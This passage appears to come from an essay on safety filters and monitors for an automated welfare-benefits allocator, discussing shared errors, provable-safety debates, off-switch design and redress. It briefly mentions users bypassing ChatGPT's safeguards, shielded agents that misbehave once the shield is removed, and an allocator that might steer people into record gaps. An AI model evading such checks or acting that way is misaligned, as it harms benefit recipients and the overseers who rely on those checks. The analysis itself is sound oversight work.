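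Henzinger and colleagues named combining monitoring with intervention as the next step. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops fairness shields that intervene, but they control the pattern of decisions rather than its long-term effect on people. An agency needs a filter for harm it can predict and a monitor to show when the filter's rule or model needs to change.

### Shared errors and reliance on the filter

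A filter adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the allocator. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the failure rates of two redundant components multiply only if the failures are independent. If the allocator and the filter each overlook 1% of dangerous cuts and their errors are independent, 1 in 10,000 dangerous cuts gets past both. If half of each one's errors come from the same outdated rent records, at least 1 in 200 does.

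Wang and colleagues identify the same danger in systems where one model both predicts outcomes and scores them. An auditor can look for it by putting old rents into a test copy of the records. If the allocator then proposes harmful cuts and the filter passes them, the two share a weakness that tuning will not fix. The filter needs another source for rents, such as tenants' bank statements.

An agent trained with a shield may also be dangerous without it, because the agent doesn't have to learn the rules that the shield enforces. Carr and colleagues found this when they suddenly removed a shield during training. Könighofer and colleagues list not having to learn the rules as an advantage, since it can simplify the agent's reward and speed up training.

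Suppose one allocator proposes 400 dangerous cuts a month and another proposes 20. A filter that catches 99% of them lets through an average of 4 a month from the first and 0.2 from the second. If the filter fails for a month, all 400 or all 20 get through. The auditor should therefore ask how many dangerous cuts the allocator proposes before filtering, and test it in a simulation without the filter. Caseworkers can also come to rely on the filter. The agency can measure this by occasionally giving them a fictitious case with an obvious error.

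### The dispute over guarantees

The vendor's claim is part of a wider dispute over whether anyone can prove that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for systems that could do serious harm. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts: a world model that predicts the system's effects, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal to extend safety filters beyond physical systems has a similar aim.

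The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without such quantitative limits, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. It describes a tool that extracts the algorithm a neural network has learned and rewrites it as ordinary code. In a toy example, a proof then showed that the code correctly adds any list of numbers.

Critics reply that people and societies are nothing like a list of numbers. They argue that biology has no complete set of rules from which to prove anything, and that even with such rules nobody could collect enough accurate data about the starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours using formal verification alongside other approaches but argues that many papers claim far too much for it. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI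 Safety*, argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour through software, data and rules face fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Young reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

A proof about scores would not have helped any of the 24 households that the panel identified. For a welfare floor, this is a bigger problem than computation. Checking a million minimum grants against a budget is easy, and a proof could rule out programming errors in that check.

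Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- **The model can include its own uncertainty.** If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error each month, that is 89% over ten years. But the agency has to justify the 0.1%, and the pilot's model was wrong about care cuts from the start.
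- **Dangerous AI implies that good models are possible.** A system that could carry out complicated plans to take control would need an accurate picture of the world, so its developers could build one too. This doesn't apply to a benefits allocator, which can ruin a household simply by stopping a payment.
- **Every approach relies on assumptions.** A world model at least makes them explicit. This reply does apply, because a caseworker who approves a cut also assumes that the household will cope, and usually nobody writes that assumption down.

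They also suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possibilities and proving safety for all of them. For households, a set wide enough to be realistic can leave no safe action, but a narrower one omits the surprises that push people below the floor. The earlier model had no safe action when it allowed a need of 3 units every month.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5. A learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is at level 1, and the vendor's model would probably belong there. At level 3, human experts fully audit a model of causes and effects. An agency might reach level 3 for arrears and eviction, where the rules are known, but could hardly do so for loneliness.

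Research since 2024 partly supports both sides. Filters now work on camera images and language-model agents, as Bajcsy and Fisac hoped. But in the heated-wax experiment described earlier, the filter worked only when a thermal camera measured the danger directly.

The vendor could avoid much of the dispute by splitting its claim in two. The agency controls its own payments, so a proof could show that the software never cuts a payment below 900 euros a month without a hearing. Finding out whether 900 euros keeps people above the floor takes interviews and statistics. Even the drug comparison supports this split, since regulators rely on trials in patients to find out whether a drug is safe.

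### Who controls the filter

Cano Córdoba observes that people still disagree about what would make an AI system trustworthy, and about who should settle the question. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally settle the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. For public benefits, this suggests that an elected body should set the floor and the permitted risk after hearing from the people who depend on them. The vendor shouldn't set either, because a lower floor makes its product look better. Moving the floor from 40 to 38, for example, could remove hundreds of recorded breaches without helping anyone.

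Rules set for everyone will miss some individual needs. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore also include needs a person states directly, such as avoiding food that would cause a severe allergic reaction. A benefits filter could let a household register that it must never lose electricity because someone there uses a ventilator.

The agency should publish every change to the rule, the model or the data, and repeat the relevant parts of the audit, because the results apply only to the version the auditor tested. This includes automatic changes. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that gradually relax their limits as an agent becomes more proficient. In a benefits office, such a shield would expose people to more risk without anyone deciding that it should.

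Someone must also be able to switch the filter off, since a faulty filter could block urgent payments. If the allocator's proposals then took effect unchecked, the switch would be an easy way around the floor. Turning off the filter should therefore also stop the allocator from making cuts, while existing payments continue. The agency could require two officials to approve the shutdown, one of them from outside the department that saves money from cuts, and have the filter turn back on automatically after a few days.

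### When the filter gets someone wrong

Suppose a man's rent rises by 150 euros a month and the agency doesn't record it. The filter gives him a score of 46, but his true score is 34. His payment hasn't changed, so he has no cut to appeal against, and nobody writes to tell him that the filter has classified him as safe.

He therefore needs the right to ask for a new assessment at any time, without having to identify a wrong decision. The agency should show him the data behind his score, and a caseworker with the power to overrule the filter should visit him. Until the visit, the agency could pay him the extra 150 euros. If his claim is mistaken, the agency loses a few hundred euros at most, but if he is right and has to wait, he could lose his home.

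If he is right, he should also get the money he missed. The agency should then check whether the same error affects anyone else, starting with his landlord's other tenants, who may not have complained.

Cano Córdoba cites guidelines from a European Commission expert group that call for clear ways to obtain redress, and develops a method for examining afterwards whether an automated system acted intentionally. The method could help an investigator find out whether an allocator steered people towards gaps in the records. The man's claim to support shouldn't depend on the answer, because he is below the floor whether the allocator or his landlord caused it.
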